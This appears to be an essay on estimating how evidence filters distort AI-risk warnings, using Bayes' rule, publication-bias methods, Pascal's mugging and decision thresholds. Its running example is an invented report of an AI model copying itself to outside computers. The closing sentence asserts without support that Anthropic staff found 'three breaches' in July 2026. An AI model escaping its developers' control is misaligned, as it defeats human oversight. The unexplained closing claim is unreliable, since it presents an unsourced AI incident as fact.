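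When well-funded opponents leave a checkable claim unchallenged, their silence is some evidence that the claim is true. Suppose they would publicly refute the claim with probability 0.8 if it were false, and would appear to refute it with probability 0.1 if it were true. Silence is then 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true (0.9) as if it is false (0.2), which raises a 50% initial probability to 82%. Opponents' failure to refute a forecast of extinction is not evidence for the forecast, because they couldn't refute it whether it was true or false.

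## Estimating the filter when the stakes are high

Most warnings have passed several filters by the time they reach a reader, and hardly anyone has measured those filters for the case in front of her. She can still make a rough estimate:

1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could settle it, and choose a prior, the probability she would give it without the report.
2. List the filters between the event and herself.
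3. For each filter, estimate how likely such a report was to get through if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. Count only reports that got through the earlier filters.
4. Multiply the estimates for each case, divide the first product by the second, and use the result as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.
5. Check the answer against a source whose filter she knows.

Measurements can replace guesswork at some stages. Examples are the limits on survey non-response, the overlap between two incident lists, and the usual delay before companies disclose an incident.

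### An engineer's story about an escaped model

In an invented example with invented numbers, a newspaper reports that an engineer at an AI company says one of its models copied itself to computers outside the company and managers are hiding the incident. The claim to test is that a model at this company copied itself to outside computers without permission in the past year. "Something worrying happened there" would be too vague, because almost any fault could confirm it. The reader's prior for the specific claim is 5%.

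| Filter | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee comes to believe it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| The employee tells a reporter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3 |
| The newspaper publishes the story | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| The reader sees it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0.13 | 0.014 | 9 | 2.7 to 30 |

The first row allows for staff who miss a real escape and staff who misread a log and believe in one that never happened. Both numbers in the second row are low because employees fear dismissal, but an employee with solid evidence is a little more willing to talk. The newspaper asks for documents, which stops more false stories than true ones. The feed is equally likely to show a frightening story whether it is true or false.

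A ratio of 9 raises the reader's probability from 5% to 32%. Each of the three uncertain ratios could be wrong by a factor of two. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the total ratio could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 72, which would put her probability between 6% and 79%. Independent errors partly cancel, so a fairer allowance is a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. That gives the table's range of 2.7 to 30 for the ratio, and a probability between 12% and 61%. The result also depends on her prior, since a ratio of 9 would raise 2% to 16% and 10% to 50%.

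A filter that stops the same share of true and false reports has a ratio of 1, however large that share is. If fear of dismissal halved both numbers in the second row, the published story would be just as strong evidence as before. But the absence of a story would be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, as it was under OpenAI's exit agreements.

The third step counts only reports that passed the earlier filters because two filters can share a weakness. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) treat it as reasonable to multiply two events' probabilities as if the events were unrelated, until one notices a connection. In their example, treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 1 is prime" as unrelated implies that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers are both prime. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. In the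 invented story, the newspaper's check may rely on the same misread log that fooled the engineer. If a false story then has a 0.7 chance of getting past the editors instead of 0.4, the ratio drops from 9 to 5.1 and the reader's estimate ends at 21%.

She may also suspect that the story reached her by another route. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe someone who averages the probabilities under the process she was told about and the one she suspects, weighted by how much she trusts the first. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival planted the story, in which case it had a 0.3 chance of reaching her whether or not it is true. The overall chance of the story reaching her is then 0.147 if it is true and 0.043 if it is false. The ratio falls to 3.4, and she ends at 15% instead of 32%. A small suspicion has such a large effect because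 a story like this one rarely arrives by the honest route. Noor and Yang give the example of a work acquaintance who emails to ask for money, a request so improbable that the recipient starts to suspect a scam.

The totals can also reveal a bad estimate. In the table, the probability that a false story of this kind reaches the reader is 1.4% per company per year. If she follows ten companies, she should expect about one false story every seven years. If she can name three from the past two years that investigators later refuted, her estimates for false stories are far too low.

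The last step adds a hypothetical outside auditor who has agreed in advance to search the company's logs and publish the result whatever it is. The auditor would find a real escape 80% of the time and, if there had been none, would wrongly report one 5% of the time. A clean result would lower the reader's probability of an escape from 32% to 9%, and a positive one would raise it to 88%. She would learn more from either result than from thinking further about the newspaper.

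### What research on publication bias offers

Scientists have a similar problem, because journals have long favoured "statistically significant" results. A result usually counts as significant if, were there no real effect, chance would produce one at least as extreme no more than one time in 20. Researchers have developed several ways to detect this filter from the published studies alone.

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies are less precise, so their estimates should scatter widely but evenly around those of the large studies, forming a funnel. If one side of the wide end is empty, journals or researchers have probably held back small studies with unwelcome results. A common test based on the plot checks whether estimates rise or fall as studies get less precise. Andrews and Kasy (2017) show in *Identification of and correction for publication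 bias* that this is a valid test for a filter, provided that small and large studies investigate equally strong effects. But the test misses some kinds of filter, and the "corrected" averages people take from it can mislead.

A p-curve uses only the significant results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. With no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If the effect is real and the studies are large enough to detect it 80% of the time, about three quarters do. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got a publishable result.

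Andrews and Kasy measure the strength of the filter using replications, in which someone repeats a published experiment on new participants. Without a filter, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse, since only the order differs. Any imbalance among published studies must come from the decision to publish. If the first pattern occurs 60 times and the second six times, journals publish significant results ten times as readily as insignificant ones. This method works only if replicators report every result, whether or not it is significant.

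For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, Andrews and Kasy estimated that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one, which makes significant results about 34 times more likely to be published. A second method, which needs only the original studies, gave a factor of about 26. Both are rough, because the margin of error on the 2.9% is nearly as large as the estimate. The researchers who replicated the experiments had also chosen each paper's most important significant finding, so the factor includes their choice as well as the journals'. Still, the data firmly rule out the possibility of no filter. After correction for this filter, 12 of the 18 results were compatible with no effect, up from two.

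The filter differed between research topics. Studies that found minimum wages significantly reduce employment were about three times as likely to be published as inconclusive ones. A collection of studies on treating children for parasitic worms seemed more likely to include insignificant results than significant ones, though chance could explain that.

Most AI warnings lack the data for any of these methods. A resignation letter has no standard error or p-value, and it can't be replicated. Surveys of researchers do have margins of error, but too few of them ask the same question to make a funnel plot useful. Counting the AI incidents that resemble old warnings wouldn't measure the filter either. Andrews and Kasy point out a similar problem with replication rates, which can be low even when there is no filter.

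Safety tests are the exception because they can be repeated. Someone could draw 50 published tests at random, rerun each on the same model, and publish every result. If 12 tests changed from alarming to reassuring and two changed from reassuring to alarming, alarming results would be about six times as likely to be published as reassuring ones. Companies would have to keep old models available for the reruns.

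Even then, the method would give only the relative odds of publication for alarming and reassuring tests. Researchers who publish every alarming test and a sixth of the reassuring ones leave the same pattern as researchers who publish half of the alarming tests and a twelfth of the reassuring ones. The relative odds are enough for interpreting a published test, but interpreting the absence of published tests would require a register of the tests researchers had planned, like the registers of medical trials.

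### Why a discounted warning returns the reader to her prior

A warning should leave a reader's estimate of a danger unchanged if it would have reached her with the same probability whether or not the danger was real. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies her prior odds by that ratio. Someone who discovers that a warning came through a strong filter often mistakenly concludes that the danger is unreal. The probability would fall to zero only if the ratio were zero, meaning that the warning could never reach the reader if the danger were real. An alarmist newspaper doesn't meet that condition, since it would print the story in either case.

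A reader who lowers her probability of danger from 10% to 1% on learning about the filter has divided her odds by 11. In effect, she has assumed that people are 11 times as likely to issue such warnings when there is no danger as when there is.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time but still produces about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. A listener who knows that the reporter mentions 100 tails whenever there are that many learns almost nothing about the coin from the report, and can't tell that it favours heads.

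Returning to the prior helps only if the prior is sound. If the reader's 10% came from years of headlines in the same feed, discounting the latest headline leaves the influence of the earlier ones in place. She would do better to build a prior from sources with a known denominator, such as surveys that report their response rates.

### When a weak argument counts against a claim

In one situation, a report in favour of a claim should lower the reader's confidence below her prior. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, includes a numerical example from an online chat. Arguments for a claim have quality scores that average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

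All four arguments score above the average for a true claim. At face value, their combined likelihood ratio is 2.3, which would raise a reader's probability from 10% to 21%. But the other six must each score below 1.07, or the advocate would have shown them instead. An argument scores below 1.07 with probability 0.54 if the claim is true and 0.73 if it is false, so each hidden argument multiplies the ratio by 0.74. Together the six reduce it to 0.40, so the reader should end at about 4%.

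If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would have a ratio of 1.29 and would still support the claim. With three or more arguments hidden, the four would count against it. A well-funded campaign that has searched for years and produces a mediocre case therefore hurts its cause more than an amateur who presents the same case.

The example requires an advocate who can recognise the best arguments and is free to use them. In the chat, Gwern suggests that a speaker may tend to offer only bad arguments, in which case hearing a weak one reveals little. Much of what people hear about AI doesn't come from such an advocate. An engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement may have to leave out her best evidence, and a social media feed selects the post that gets the most reactions, which may not be the best argued. The rule applies better to a company that vouches for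 its own model. The company can search all its test results, so if it offers only a vague reassurance, people have reason to worry a little more.

No one can do this kind of reasoning perfectly. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski imagines an ideal listener who believes that the speaker never lies and could be reciting the output of any computer program. Her beliefs need only be consistent enough that the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1. Demski argues that fully accounting for the filter can still be enormously hard to compute, even if the speaker is simple enough for her to predict the next remark. To know why the speaker said one thing, she may need to know everything the speaker will go on to say, including the results of long proofs.

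A newspaper reader can settle for comparing two or three plausible filters, which is easy. But this leaves out all the other filters, so she has good reason to give a range instead of a ratio to two decimal places.

### When the discount changes the decision

Whether a discount matters depends on what the reader, or a government, is deciding. If a precaution costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000, its expected benefit is 100 times the probability of the loss. In general,

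probability above which a precaution pays = cost / (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

which here is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Suppose an official who believed a warning at 10% learns how selectively it reached her and lowers her estimate to 3%. The table shows the expected gain from three precautions that each remove a tenth of the risk but differ in cost.

| Cost of the precaution | Pays above | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 3% |
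|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 5% | 5 | −2 |
| 20 | 20% | −10 | −17 |

The discount reverses the decision only in the middle row. At either probability, she should buy the cheap precaution and refuse the expensive one, so a long argument about the filter would not change either decision.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares emergency rooms with criminal courts, which both set the burden of proof according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks, and courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones.

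His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management put the risk of a catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 per launch, while NASA's engineers put it at about one in 100. Suppose a delay costs 1 and prevents a failure that would cost 10,000. Its expected benefit is 0.1 at NASA management's estimate and 100 at the engineers'. The company's managers acted as a suppressing filter, and in this case the filter did determine the outcome.

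A risk can be worth taking seriously at a low probability, but some responses need a higher probability to justify them because they could make the risk worse. Slowing down careful AI companies, for example, might hand the lead to careless ones. Suppose a precaution has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth. On average it reduces the risk by only a fiftieth, so the threshold for a cost of 1 rises from 1% to 5%. Discounting the estimate from 10% to 3% now changes the decision, because it moves the estimate below the threshold.

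### Pascal's mugger and the optimizer's curse

A weakness of the threshold formula is that whoever states the size of the loss can push the threshold as low as they like. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this in *Pascal's mugging*, using Yudkowsky's name for the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet that is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

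EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains that, unlike Pascal's wager on God, the story involves no infinite quantities, so the mathematics of infinity can't be the cause of the strange result. Discounting the mugger's word doesn't solve the problem either, because he can always raise his offer. Pascal was safer earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offered a large sum of money and Pascal replied that the larger the sum, the less he believed in it. A swindler will name whatever figure persuades his victim, so the figure is weak evidence of what he can deliver.

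*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of value. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint instead of a wallet, and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that a small act could affect it.

Price replies that the objection is reasonable but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for someone whose own estimate is 3% after discounting, but not for someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion and acts only because the future could hold trillions of lives. One can test whether the case for a precaution depends on an astronomical loss by shrinking the loss. At 3%, the precaution that costs 1 is still worth taking if the loss is about 340 instead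 of 1,000, so the case for it doesn't depend on an astronomical figure.

Choosing among many estimates creates a subtler danger. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. In one of the paper's examples, reproduced in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

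The problem shrinks when one option really is better, but less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error, which raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

The same thing happens when dangers compete for attention. If 20 dangers are equally serious, and estimates of their size are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate will typically be about 70 times too high. The danger with that estimate is also the most likely to get headlines and donations. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true sizes of dangers vary about as much as the errors do, a danger that looks 100 times worse than a typical one should be treated as about ten times worse.

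The curse also applies to precautions. If an official chooses the most promising of several proposals because its backers say it would remove a tenth of the risk, it may well remove only a twentieth, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 2%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability if the expert's argument is sound. The reader needs

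P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

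Assuming that an expert's argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong is generous to the expert. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. Their test case was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about such experiments. No single human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, though a second, independent argument would help.

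The same formula lowers very high estimates. Someone who argues that AI is 99% certain to kill everyone might have a 30% chance of being wrong somewhere. If the risk would be 5% should her argument be flawed, the overall estimate falls to 71%. Ord and colleagues expect little change to estimates near 10%, but they have in mind arguments that almost never fail. Arguments about future AI are much more likely to be flawed. If one puts the risk at 10% but has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 1%, the overall estimate is 5.5%, still well above the 1% threshold.

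Bostrom's mugger uses a version of this reasoning when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". But if Pascal's reasons for doubting him are flawed, Pascal should return to the probability he should have given magic without those reasons, which can be extremely small, far below one in a thousand. The possibility of error keeps the probability of a disaster from being very low only if the disaster would be fairly plausible without the argument against it.

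### When to investigate first

An official who can't decide whether to act on a warning or dismiss it may be able to pay someone to find out more. The auditor from the invented story detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The table compares three policies by their expected gain over doing nothing, before subtracting the auditor's fee.

| Cost of the precaution | Probability of the danger | Dismiss | Act at once | Investigate, then decide |
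|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0 | −2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 3% | 0 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 9 | 9.0 |

In the first row, an alarm from the auditor would raise the probability from 3% to 33%, which easily justifies paying 5 for the precaution. Without an alarm, she would not pay for it. The audit is therefore worth buying at any price below 2.0, even though the warning alone is too weak to act on. In the second row, the audit is worth up to 2.4, because a clean result would spare her a precaution she would otherwise have paid for.

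The audit is worthless in the last row because even a clean result would leave the probability at 2.3%, above the 1% threshold, so she would take the precaution whatever the auditor found. Investigating is worthwhile only if at least one possible result would change the decision and the investigation costs less than the improvement is worth.

The audit also has to finish in time. In the second row, if waiting for the audit would eliminate more than about 30% of the precaution's benefit, she should act at once, even if the audit is free. Companies that dislike a rule have a reason to ask for more study, so she should decide in advance when the study ends and which result would lead her to act.

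Many warnings about AI catastrophe rest partly on claims about past events. An audit can't settle whether AI will one day end human control over the world, but checking those claims can take little work. When Anthropic's staff finally searched their test records in July 2026, they identified all three breaches by the next day.
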